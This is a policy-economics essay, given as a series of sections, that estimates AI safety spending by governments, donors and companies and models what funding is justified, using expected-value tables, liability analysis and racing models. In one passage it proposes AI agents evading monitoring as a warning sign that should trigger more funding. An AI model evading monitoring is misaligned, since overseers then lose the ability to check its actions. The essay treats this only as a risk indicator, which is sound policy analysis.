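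The company's compute commitments would be the wrong base for this calculation because some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A week after that report, an amended filing put the commitments at $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Taking 6% of that would give $54 billion for safety, about 50 times the yearly estimate.

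### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment in July 2023 and promised it the 20%. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute, which agrees with what Fortune's sources said.

As OpenAI grew, the fixed amount of compute it had promised became a much smaller share of its total. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates OpenAI's compute in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. If OpenAI had secured about as much compute by July 2023 as it had in use at the end of that year, its pledge was equivalent to 20,000 H100s.

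| End of year | OpenAI's compute, in H100 equivalents | Pledged 20,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 5% |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.2% |

OpenAI may also have counted chips that it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and had an average of roughly a million H100 equivalents, so even 20,000 chips would have cost about $320 million a year. That is comparable to a low estimate of all AI safety donations.

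OpenAI has published no later figure like Anthropic's. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, does not set any amount of compute for safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job and publish totals that separate capabilities research from everything else. The total for everything else would give a rough upper limit on safety research, even if people could not agree on exactly which jobs counted as safety research.

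### Counting papers

Publications are easier to observe than compute. In January 2026, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). An AI model estimated from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety. Based on these ratings, Finke estimated that safety's share of publications had risen over time at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and clearly fallen at Anthropic, despite Anthropic's reputation as the most safety-minded of the three.

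The result for Anthropic is doubtful. A reader pointed out that Finke's count had missed a separate alignment blog, the only place where much of Anthropic's safety work appears. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams might simply have begun to publish more. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

A more serious problem with using papers to estimate spending is that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and publishes all of the safety work but only a quarter of the capabilities work. Half of its papers will be about safety, although safety is a fifth of its projects. DeepMind's figures are also biased in the other direction, because it publishes a lot of work in biology and other sciences that has little to do with its leading models.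 And a paper that took two people a month counts as much as one that took 50 people a year. Paper counts may show a change in what a company chooses to publish, but they are too indirect for estimating its safety budget.

### The account by payer

The table lists the main figures. Its rows overlap and cover different periods, so adding them up would give a meaningless total.

| Payer | Amount | Status | What to watch for |
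|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $88 million a year | Spent (yearly budget) | May include money passed on to the Alignment Project |
| Alignment Project | about $36 million | Pledged | Several payers, including OpenAI |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | about $10 million a year | Spent (yearly budget) | Also works on standards |
| Canada | about $7 million a year | Pledged | Five-year promise |
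| EU AI Office | about $10 million | Pledged | Contracts, not a yearly budget |
| AI safety grantmakers | hundreds of millions a year | Spent (estimate) | Includes Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Pledged | No deadline; includes health research |
| New donors with AI wealth | $40 billion a year | Projected | All causes; depends on share listings |
| Anthropic's donation matching | $2 billion in one quarter | Charged, not in cash | All causes; charities will spend it later |
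| Anthropic's safety compute | $1.0–1.3 billion in 2026 | Projected | Based on one week |

Companies also give away compute, which is hard to value. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for instance, offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's service. The credits probably cost the company less than their face value.

### Totals for 2025 and 2026

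Estimating total spending requires guesses about the companies that have disclosed nothing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Gan cites an estimate that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went to research. If that share holds in 2026, its research compute will cost about $25 billion. The share of this going to safety is assumed to be 1% in the narrow count, 3% in the middle count, and 6%, Anthropic's share, in the broad count. Each count includes the same amount for Google, Meta and xAI combined as for OpenAI. That may be too low, since their leading labs together had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

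The narrow count for Anthropic is based on the assumption that half of the labeled work concerns catastrophes. The broad count doubles every company's figure to allow for salaries, screening systems and dual-purpose research. The 2025 column applies the middle shares to OpenAI's $16 billion and to the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training models. The Anthropic amount is a press figure reported by Epoch AI.

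| Payer, in millions of dollars | 2025, middle | 2026, narrow | 2026, middle | 2026, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Donors | 300 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Anthropic | 250 | 500 | 1,100 | 2,600 |
| OpenAI | 240 | 250 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Google, Meta and xAI | 240 | 250 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Total | about 1,100 | 1,400 | 3,200 | 9,800 |

Only the government row and Anthropic's middle figure are based on anything close to disclosed spending. In the broad count, companies that have published no estimate of their safety spending account for more than 60% of the total, so one accurate figure from OpenAI or Google would improve these estimates more than any further work on grants.

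By the middle count, spending on AI safety nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Most of the increase comes from companies buying more compute. The count uses a constant share of research for safety, so spending on making models more capable would have grown just as fast.

Spending on AI safety, however it is defined, is far smaller than investment in AI chips and data centers. Epoch AI expects that investment to approach $1 trillion a year worldwide in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world output.

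| Count for 2026 | Share of AI investment | Compared with US GDP | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: $1.4 billion | 0.14% | 0.005% | about 0.001% |
| Middle: $3.2 billion | 0.3% | 0.01% | about 0.003% |
| Broad: $9.8 billion | 1% | 0.03% | about 0.009% |

Even the broad count is less than the $12.9 billion that the US government alone spent on health security in 2017. Public money makes up only 2% to 7% of the 2026 totals. Companies decide how to spend most of the rest, and they can move chips from safety research to other work at any time.

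## The level of public funding that follows

A government can judge whether a safety program is worth funding without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is. To break even, the program must reduce the risk of everyone's death by at least its cost divided by the total value of the lives at stake. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, a $1 billion program to protect 340 million Americans must reduce that risk by about one in 3.4 million. This break-even effectiveness depends heavily on whose lives the government counts.

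| Whose lives count | People | Value per life | Fall in risk at which $1 billion breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 69 million | £2 million ($2.7 million) | 1 in 180,000 |
| United States | 340 million | $10 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| The OECD's 38 members | 1.4 billion | $7.1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| The whole world | 8 billion | $2.7 million | 1 in 22 million |

A program has to be about 18 times as effective to pass the British test as the American one, because Britain has a fifth of America's population and its official value per life is about a quarter of the American $10 million. Chevalier notes that research on European attitudes to risk gives values about half as high as American ones, so the official British value may be too low. At $5 million per life, the British threshold would be about one in 345,000.

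### Why each country pays too little

Suppose a $1 billion program would lower the chance of human extinction by 2 in 10 million. That reduction is worth $680 million to the United States and $37 million to Britain, so neither would pay for the program alone. It is worth $2 billion to the OECD's members together, twice the program's cost. Each country also gains if another one pays, which tempts all of them to wait, a problem economists call free-riding.

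Chevalier points out that people who stayed home during Covid mostly protected themselves, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Research that prevents extinction, by contrast, protects everyone, whoever pays for it. Countries do sometimes share such work. After NASA deflected a harmless asteroid in 2022, Europe launched a mission to inspect the result, with American scientists taking part.

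Free-riding doesn't explain who pays for AI safety now. Britain has less to gain than the United States, yet its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. Britain may value things that the calculation leaves out, such as early knowledge of new models.

### A table of justified spending

Finding the best budget, as opposed to testing one program, requires a curve for how quickly returns diminish. The one used here assumes that each 1% rise in total safety spending removes a constant percentage of the remaining risk:

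risk = *p* × (*T* / $32 billion)^(−*e*).

Here *p* is the chance of extinction within ten years if spending stays at its present level, and *T* is total world spending on AI safety over those ten years. The $32 billion is ten years of spending at the middle estimate for 2026. The percentage removed is the elasticity, *e*.

The low, middle and high values of *e* are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The middle value is the minimum that Jones considers plausible. At a risk of 1%, the next $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.3, 3 or 31 in a million, respectively. For comparison, Shulman and Thornley assumed a reduction of 2.5 in a million for their package.

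The benefits arrive after ten years. Discounted at 3% a year, the value of all American lives falls from $3.4 quadrillion to $2.53 quadrillion. With the middle values, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A 1% chance of losing $2.53 quadrillion is an expected loss of $25.3 trillion.
2. Raising total spending by 1% removes 0.01% of that loss, which is worth $2.53 billion.
3. The extra 1% stops being worthwhile when it costs $2.53 billion, so the best total is about $253 billion.
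4. The risk falls slightly along the way, which lowers the best total to $248 billion.
5. Subtracting the $32 billion that people would spend anyway leaves $216 billion, or $22 billion a year.

If step 3 gives less than $32 billion, the best amount of extra spending is zero.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Low effectiveness (*e* = 0.001) | Middle (*e* = 0.01) | High (*e* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
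| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | $18 billion a year |
| 1% | 0 | $22 billion a year | $167 billion a year |
| 10% | $22 billion a year | $239 billion a year | $1.4 trillion a year |

The middle figure is about 0.07% of US GDP. Spending that much would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.98%, but would save 69,000 American lives in expectation. The largest figure, over 4% of GDP, is somewhat too high because the curve doesn't account for each extra dollar being a greater sacrifice as the budget grows.

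In two of the three cells with zero public funding, the optimal total spending is $25 billion, not far below the $32 billion that people would spend anyway. Using the transport department's VSL of $14.2 million would raise public funding in both cells to about $400 million a year. In the third cell, where both the risk and the effectiveness are low, the world already spends about 13 times the optimal amount.

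Discounting at 7% instead of 3% lowers the middle figure to $14 billion and the other positive figures by roughly a third. The same cells are zero at both rates.

Growth in company spending matters more. The calculation gives the best total for all payers, so if companies and donors raised their spending to an average of $20 billion a year, the government's part in the middle case would fall to about $5 billion. If the OECD's members chose a budget together, however, the middle figure would rise to nearly $70 billion a year. The United States could pay half of that and still gain, because an extra $13 billion a year would buy it an extra $26 billion of safety.

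### What the objections change

The table below shows how the main objections to expected value would change the middle figure of $22 billion.

| Change to the method | Extra spending per year |
|---|---|
| Give no weight to future generations | $22 billion (they already have none) |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000, judging the whole program | $22 billion |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000, judging each year separately | 0 |
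| Put a ceiling on value, half of which a billion lives would reach | $15 billion |
| Give extra weight to the worst outcome (Buchak's rule with *p*²) | $46 billion |
| Halve the effectiveness because the estimate is noisy | $9 billion |
| Consider only the worst possible outcome (maximin) | 0 |

The ten-year program lowers the chance of extinction by 2 in 10,000, which passes Buffon's threshold, but a single year of the program does not pass it. This is a reason to judge the policy as a whole, as Pruss suggests.

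The serious objection is that the effectiveness of the spending is a guess. If the true elasticity is less than about an eighth of the middle value, the justified spending falls from $22 billion to zero. The objection that AI probabilities are unreliable has a similar effect, because it makes it hard to choose a row of the table, even though the figures in each row stay the same.

### Comparison with present budgets

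The middle figure is more than 2,000 times the roughly $10 million a year that Congress gives the US center that tests AI models. It is less than twice the $12.9 billion the federal government spent on health security in 2017.

Asteroid defense received roughly $300 million in 2025, according to Chevalier, who puts the chance of an impact that destroys the United States at about 2.4 in 100,000 per decade. Even a 0.1% risk from AI would be about 40 times larger, yet the testing center gets a thirtieth of the money. Some of the difference is justified because engineers know how to deflect an asteroid. The asteroid budget also implies a value of only $0.75 million per life, and a government that used that value would add no funding for AI in the middle case.

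Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers is close to $1 trillion a year, so a 2% tax on that investment would raise about $20 billion a year, though no single country could collect all of it.

### Proposals made in 2026

The proposals before Congress are far smaller than any positive figure in the table. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $28 million for the testing center, up from $11 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut the budget of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although over a third of the 2026 total was for projects chosen by members of Congress.

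A House committee unanimously approved a bill authorizing $20 million a year for the center through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the center needed. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, also includes $100 million a year for three years, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress must still provide the money in a separate bill.

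The Institute for Progress (IFP) asked for at least $84 million a year for the center, and cited the America First Policy Institute's request for $50 million to $100 million. IFP also wanted $80 million a year for a national system to detect new pathogens early.

| Proposal | Yearly amount | Fall in extinction risk that would justify one year's money |
|---|---|---|
| House committee's bill | $20 million | 1 in 126 million |
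| White House request | $28 million | 1 in 90 million |
| IFP's pathogen detection system | $80 million | 1 in 32 million |
| IFP's minimum for the testing center | $84 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 1 in 25 million |

The last column uses the discounted value of American lives. At a 1% risk of extinction, the $100 million would have to remove only 0.0004% of the risk.

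Other federal spending decisions involve much larger sums. The White House also proposed cutting about $707 million from the main civilian cyberdefense agency, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). That is over 40 times the increase it wanted for the testing center, and better cyberdefense is one of the main protections against AI-enabled attacks. In July the government pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in federally backed science (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026).

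### How fast to increase spending

No agency could spend $22 billion well next year. IFP's plan for the testing center would pay for 184 people at about $460,000 each, including equipment and other costs. At that rate, $22 billion would pay for some 48,000 people. By IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical ways to verify how others use their AI chips. An agency could spend money faster on computing power and medical stockpiles than on hiring, but it would also need people to manage them.

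The next few budgets are easier to set than the final one, because every positive figure in the table is far more than the government could use at first. Someone who thinks the right amount is $18 billion a year and someone who thinks it is $1.4 trillion should support the same first step. A reasonable start would be $200 million a year, with $100 million for the testing center, $80 million for pathogen detection and $20 million for measuring what safety work achieves. If the total doubled every year, it would pass $22 billion in the eighth year. The first five years would cost $6.2 billion, which is the most the country would lose by then if the right amount was zero.

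Doubling spending each year may be too slow if the danger is only a few years away. Tripling it each year would cost $24 billion over the first five years and bring annual spending above $22 billion in the sixth. The government should move to the faster pace only if independent reviewers find that the latest grants were about as good as the earlier ones.

Measuring effectiveness deserves early funding because the best budget depends heavily on the result. Suppose the risk is 1% and the three values of *e* are equally likely. If a government had to set a ten-year budget without learning more, its best choice would be to add $68 billion a year. If it could learn the true value first, it would add nothing, $22 billion or $167 billion a year, depending on the value, and the average gain would be about $450 billion higher over the decade. Even a study with a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the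 true value would be worth $450 million. To measure effectiveness, a government could give similar research teams different amounts of money and have outsiders test the results on newer models.

Spending should also respond to warning signs. IFP wants the testing center to work with companies on "if-then" commitments, which require a stated response if a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk. Public funding could work the same way. Suitable triggers would be a clear speedup in AI progress as AI takes over AI research, a trial in which AI significantly helps novices make dangerous viruses, or a rise in the rate at which AI agents evade monitoring. IFP reports that independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, and that AI's measured help to novices was not significant in mid-2025. If officials raised their estimate of the risk from 1% to 10% because of such signs,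 the middle figure would rise from $22 billion to $239 billion.

The ordinary budget process is too slow to keep up with changes in AI. In June 2026, NIST was preparing its request for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills for fiscal 2027 in mid-November, six weeks after that fiscal year had begun. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that pace, it would grow nearly fivefold in the 16 months between June 2026 and October 2027. Congress could instead approve a reserve in advance and let an agency draw on it only when a specified condition is met.

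### The case for spending less

Other programs may save more lives for the same money. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used Jones's results in the blog post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* to argue for increasing AI safety funding more than a thousandfold. A reader replied that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of a VSL of $10 million. Impatient_Longtermist answered that Jones was addressing officials, who count the lives of their own citizens and use standard government values for them.

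That reply is fair, but it doesn't apply to a government that also values foreign lives. With the middle values, the first extra $1 billion for AI safety would save about 25,000 lives worldwide in expectation, at $40,000 each. Global health programs save a life for about an eighth of that, and their results are far more certain. AI safety costs slightly less per life than global health, at $4,000, only if its effectiveness is high.

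For a government that counts only American lives, the first $1 billion spent on AI safety saves about 1,060 lives in expectation, at roughly $940,000 each. That is a good price by official standards, but any domestic program that reliably saves lives for less should come first. Vaccine capacity is a strong candidate. By Glennerster and colleagues' figures, the US share would bring a net gain of about $24 per up-front dollar, whereas the first dollars for AI safety return about $8 each in the middle case. A government with limited money should therefore fund vaccine capacity first, though the two together would be a small part of the federal budget.

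Public programs can also be badly run. The American testing center has lacked a permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to have three of the center's senior officials report to the White House. Some critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others think the move could bring it more attention and money. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop.

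More money will achieve little if the center can't keep its staff or publish its findings. IFP itself considers the center's autonomy more important than its size. Congress could make most of an increase conditional on a permanent director and regular public reports, and send the rest through research agencies or prizes that pay only for working results. If Congress can do neither, the low-effectiveness column applies, and it justifies extra spending only when the risk is well above 1%.

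## The level of company and donor funding that follows

Companies control most of the money spent on AI safety, but a catastrophe would cost them far less than it would cost everyone else. A company worth $1 trillion that faces a 1% chance of ruin has an expected loss of $10 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1% chance that all Americans die is an expected loss of $34 trillion, 3,400 times as much. A $1 billion safety program would therefore break even for the company if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, but for the country it would need to lower it by only 1 in 3.4 million.

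On the curve used for the public budget, a company that cared only about its own survival would want the whole world to spend about $100 million on AI safety over ten years at the middle effectiveness, and about $1.4 billion at the high one. Anthropic alone spends roughly $1 billion a year, so it must have reasons for spending beyond its own survival.

AI companies fund safety work partly because customers pay more for systems they can rely on. They also want to keep their staff, who are hard to replace. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Companies also want to protect their reputations. Gan notes that Anthropic told investors it had delayed some releases so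 that safety measures could keep pace. But these motives mostly favor safety work with visible results, because a hidden flaw that becomes dangerous only in a much more capable model doesn't reduce sales today.

### What liability can and can't do

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. If the accident happened, the harm would be $10 trillion, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of it.

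Now suppose the company can halve the chance of the accident for $8 billion, and society gains $50 billion as a result. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, the precaution saves the company only $5 billion in expected payments, so it has no financial reason to take it. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the precaution saves the company its whole expected liability of $10 billion and is worth taking.

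Shavell concludes that a company's inability to pay damages weakens its care less under negligence than under strict liability. But a negligence rule requires courts to decide what proper care is, which is difficult when researchers disagree about which alignment methods work. A company that takes proper care also isn't liable for the remaining danger, so it may build a system that nobody should build.

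Insurance doesn't close the gap. At a fair price, full cover for the accident would cost $100 billion, and $90 billion of that would pay for losses the company would otherwise leave to the victims. The company would have little reason to buy this policy, and no insurer could pay the claim. Insurers can also cap their payouts or exclude AI harms. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. An insurer can check whether a company ran a safety test, but can't yet check whether its alignment training worked.

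To get around the limit on what companies can pay, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that courts would impose them for smaller harms linked to an uninsurable risk. If a type of failure causes 100 small accidents for every one that kills a million people, each small accident would carry punitive damages of $10 trillion / 100, or $100 billion, which a $1 trillion company could pay. If the rare accident would kill all Americans instead, the damages for each small accident would be $34 trillion, which the company couldn't pay. Small accidents would have to be at least 3,400 times as common as the catastrophe for the method to work in full.

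Nobody knows that ratio, and estimating it is about as hard as estimating the probability of extinction. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works badly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to come with any warning. Liability also can't reasonably make a company pay for the danger it creates by provoking its rivals to hurry.

### Racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety lowers the risk of catastrophe. Each firm puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition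 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on this pressure. The model asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly dangers, before companies accept the delay. If they decide together, the answer is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. If each of three companies decides alone, it is

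*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = about 8.3%.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the discount rate, *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. The first term is three times the discount rate because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second term is the incentive to win. Gan set *κ* so that racing companies would put half of their compute into capability research, so the 8.3% depends on an assumption about how hard companies race. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the figure falls to 1.7%.

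One company's restraint lowers the risk less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three almost stop, it falls to 6%. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two evenly matched firms may pause without government help when their systems are only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, but that they race when the systems are far ahead.

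### How much compute Gan's model gives to safety

Gan's allocation model studies a single company under a regulator. The main calculation has five steps.

1. At full speed, the company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Its AI surpasses top experts after 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way.
2. The regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received in those months. That value grows with the square root of their compute, so their share can fall to 35.2%, because √(35.2/45) is 0.885.
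3. Safety receives the difference, which raises its share to 14.8%.
4. With the diminishing returns that Gan assumes, safety learning speeds up by 36%.
5. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7%.

If the company does more of the safety work early, for the same total sacrifice by customers, the chance falls to 51%. Safety then starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5% halfway up the model's scale of capability. Early findings protect against every later model, and early work takes less from customers because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the early plan lowers it to 14%.

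All of these risk figures are assumed. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which makes safety research look very effective. In the model, tripling safety's share of compute cuts the cumulative hazard by 38%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.44. That is more than four times the high value used for the public budget and 44 times the middle one. At the middle value, tripling the share would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 74.6%.

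### Whether customers or capability research should pay

A company can also take extra safety compute from capability research, which delays later models and gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. In Gan's baseline, compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more than the same amount taken from customers.

The drawback is that the finished system also arrives later. If the chips that capability research no longer needs once the system is finished could serve customers immediately, customers lose a lot with each month of delay, and it is better to take the compute from them now. If those chips would sit idle, capability research should give up compute too. The two options break even when customers would get 63.5% of all compute after the system is finished.

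The safety budget should also come out of capability research if that research already uses more than about 64% of compute, or if customers would otherwise lose more than about 30% of their service. In Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests taking the budget from capability research, though not all of that spending is research. At the 11.5% budget, where the compute comes from matters less than when the safety work is done. If safety work is done early, also cutting capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

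### What share companies should spend in 2026

The public budget calculation gives the best total spending for all payers combined, so it also implies a share for companies. If Google, Meta and xAI together spend as much on compute as OpenAI, the leading companies' compute will cost about $129 billion in 2026. The table uses the middle effectiveness value, counts only American lives and subtracts the $600 million a year that governments and donors already provide.

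| Chance of extinction within ten years | Best total per year | Companies' share of 2026 compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.5 billion | 1.5% |
| 1% | $25 billion | 19% |
| 10% | $242 billion | more than all of it |

Companies now spend about 2% by the middle count, so the 0.1% row implies no increase. In the 1% row, the share would fall from 19% to about 9% if compute spending doubled and the best total stayed the same. No company has a financial reason to go from 2% to 19% alone, so an increase that large would need a law or public money.

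Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of AI research budgets. For a company that uses 60% to 73% of its compute for research, that comes to 20% to 24% of its total compute, which is close to the 19%. However, Gan notes that this third covers ethical use as well as safety, so part of it would go to addressing harms well short of catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project would eventually require companies to use 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety, leaving 5% for capability research. The limit on capability research lowers the risk most. In Gan's racing model, holding every company to 5% extends the 18 months to about 33 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, even if safety stays at 5%. Raising safety to 25% without limiting capability research lowers the chance only to 53.6%, because the companies take compute from customers and race faster. The model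 exaggerates this response because its companies earn nothing from customers during the race.

### Relabeling and a tax on chips

A company could meet a minimum safety share by relabeling existing work as safety work, such as making its AI agents more dependable. The AI Futures Project's proposed publication rule would discourage this, since rivals would share any gain in capabilities. But companies would keep their best code out of published experiments, which could make the findings less useful, so the project would let auditors approve exceptions. It would start the minimum at 5% because that share would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

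The tax on AI chips that Jones suggested would raise money without anyone deciding which research counts as safety, but it would barely slow the race. If a 2% tax led companies to buy 2% fewer chips, research would slow by about 1% under Gan's square-root assumption, and a head start would be worth as much as before. The tax would also fall on harmless computing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few firms, giving them more resources can lower the risk, because they spend part of the money on safety. In that case, a tax could do some harm unless the government spent the revenue well.

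### The White House accord and the antitrust suit

The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to much less than any of these proposals would. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia each made a voluntary commitment to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

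The accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety, limit companies' speed or impose penalties, and it doesn't require companies to publish the audits. Good audits could still make safety research more productive. In Gan's racing model, companies respond to such an improvement by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

Companies that try to slow down together also face legal risk. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Gan distinguishes standards for safety and pace from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A minimum share set by law would remove the need for a private agreement and bind companies that refused to join one.

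### When a donor should choose AI safety

For a donor, the cost of saving one life in expectation through AI safety is

*T* / (*e* × *p* × *N*),

where *T* is what everyone will spend on AI safety over the decade, *e* is the elasticity, *p* is the chance of extinction and *N* is the number of people at risk. The table uses $32 billion and 8 billion people.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Low effectiveness (*e* = 0.001) | Middle (*e* = 0.01) | High (*e* = 0.1) |
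|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4 million | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 1% | $400,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $4,000 | $400 |

Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so AI safety is the better choice only if *e* × *p* is above 0.001. At the middle values, nets save ten times as many lives per dollar. With a 10% risk and high effectiveness, AI safety remains the better choice until the total for the decade reaches about $260 billion, which would justify spending roughly $23 billion a year more than now.

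A donor who thinks all nine cells equally likely would pay an average of about $2,900 per life saved, slightly better than nets. But 81% of the expected lives saved come from the most favorable cell, so that donor is relying mostly on one optimistic guess. Counting future people changes the answer more easily. A donor who gives full weight to nine future people for each person alive today would break even at the middle values, without counting trillions of lives. The tiny chance that one gift is decisive is not by itself a reason against giving, because many gifts add up.

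Spending by companies and governments makes donations less valuable. If they raised the decade's total to $248 billion, the best amount for the United States in the middle case, donors to AI safety would pay about $310,000 per life saved. If each donated dollar led a company to spend 50 cents less of its own money, that cost would double.

The formula treats all safety money alike, but companies spend most of theirs on compute for their own research. A donor can look for work that companies neglect, such as independent testing. Suppose this work receives $5 billion over the decade, and each 1% increase removes 0.01% of the risk. At a 1% risk, saving a life would then cost about $6,250. This assumption is generous because it gives a sixth of the field's money the same effect that the earlier calculation gave all of it. Even so, saving a life with nets would cost less.

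Donors can also pay for scrutiny that companies can't credibly buy. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports distrust of safety evaluators because of their industry ties and shared investors and funders. An evaluator who might lose a contract after a harsh report has a reason to soften it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator who depends on a company would report a serious flaw 60% of the time, and one with secure outside money 90% of the time. The outside money would then lead to 50% more warnings, which illustrates how much independence could be worth. A donor whose wealth is in AI company shares provides less independence, so evaluators should draw on several funders without depending on any one.

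Fist and colleagues suggest that donations could also fund prizes for technology that can verify how others use AI chips. Donors pay a prize only for a result that works, so they lose little if the research fails. Companies have little reason to pay for this technology themselves, since much of its value comes from enforcing limits on all of them.
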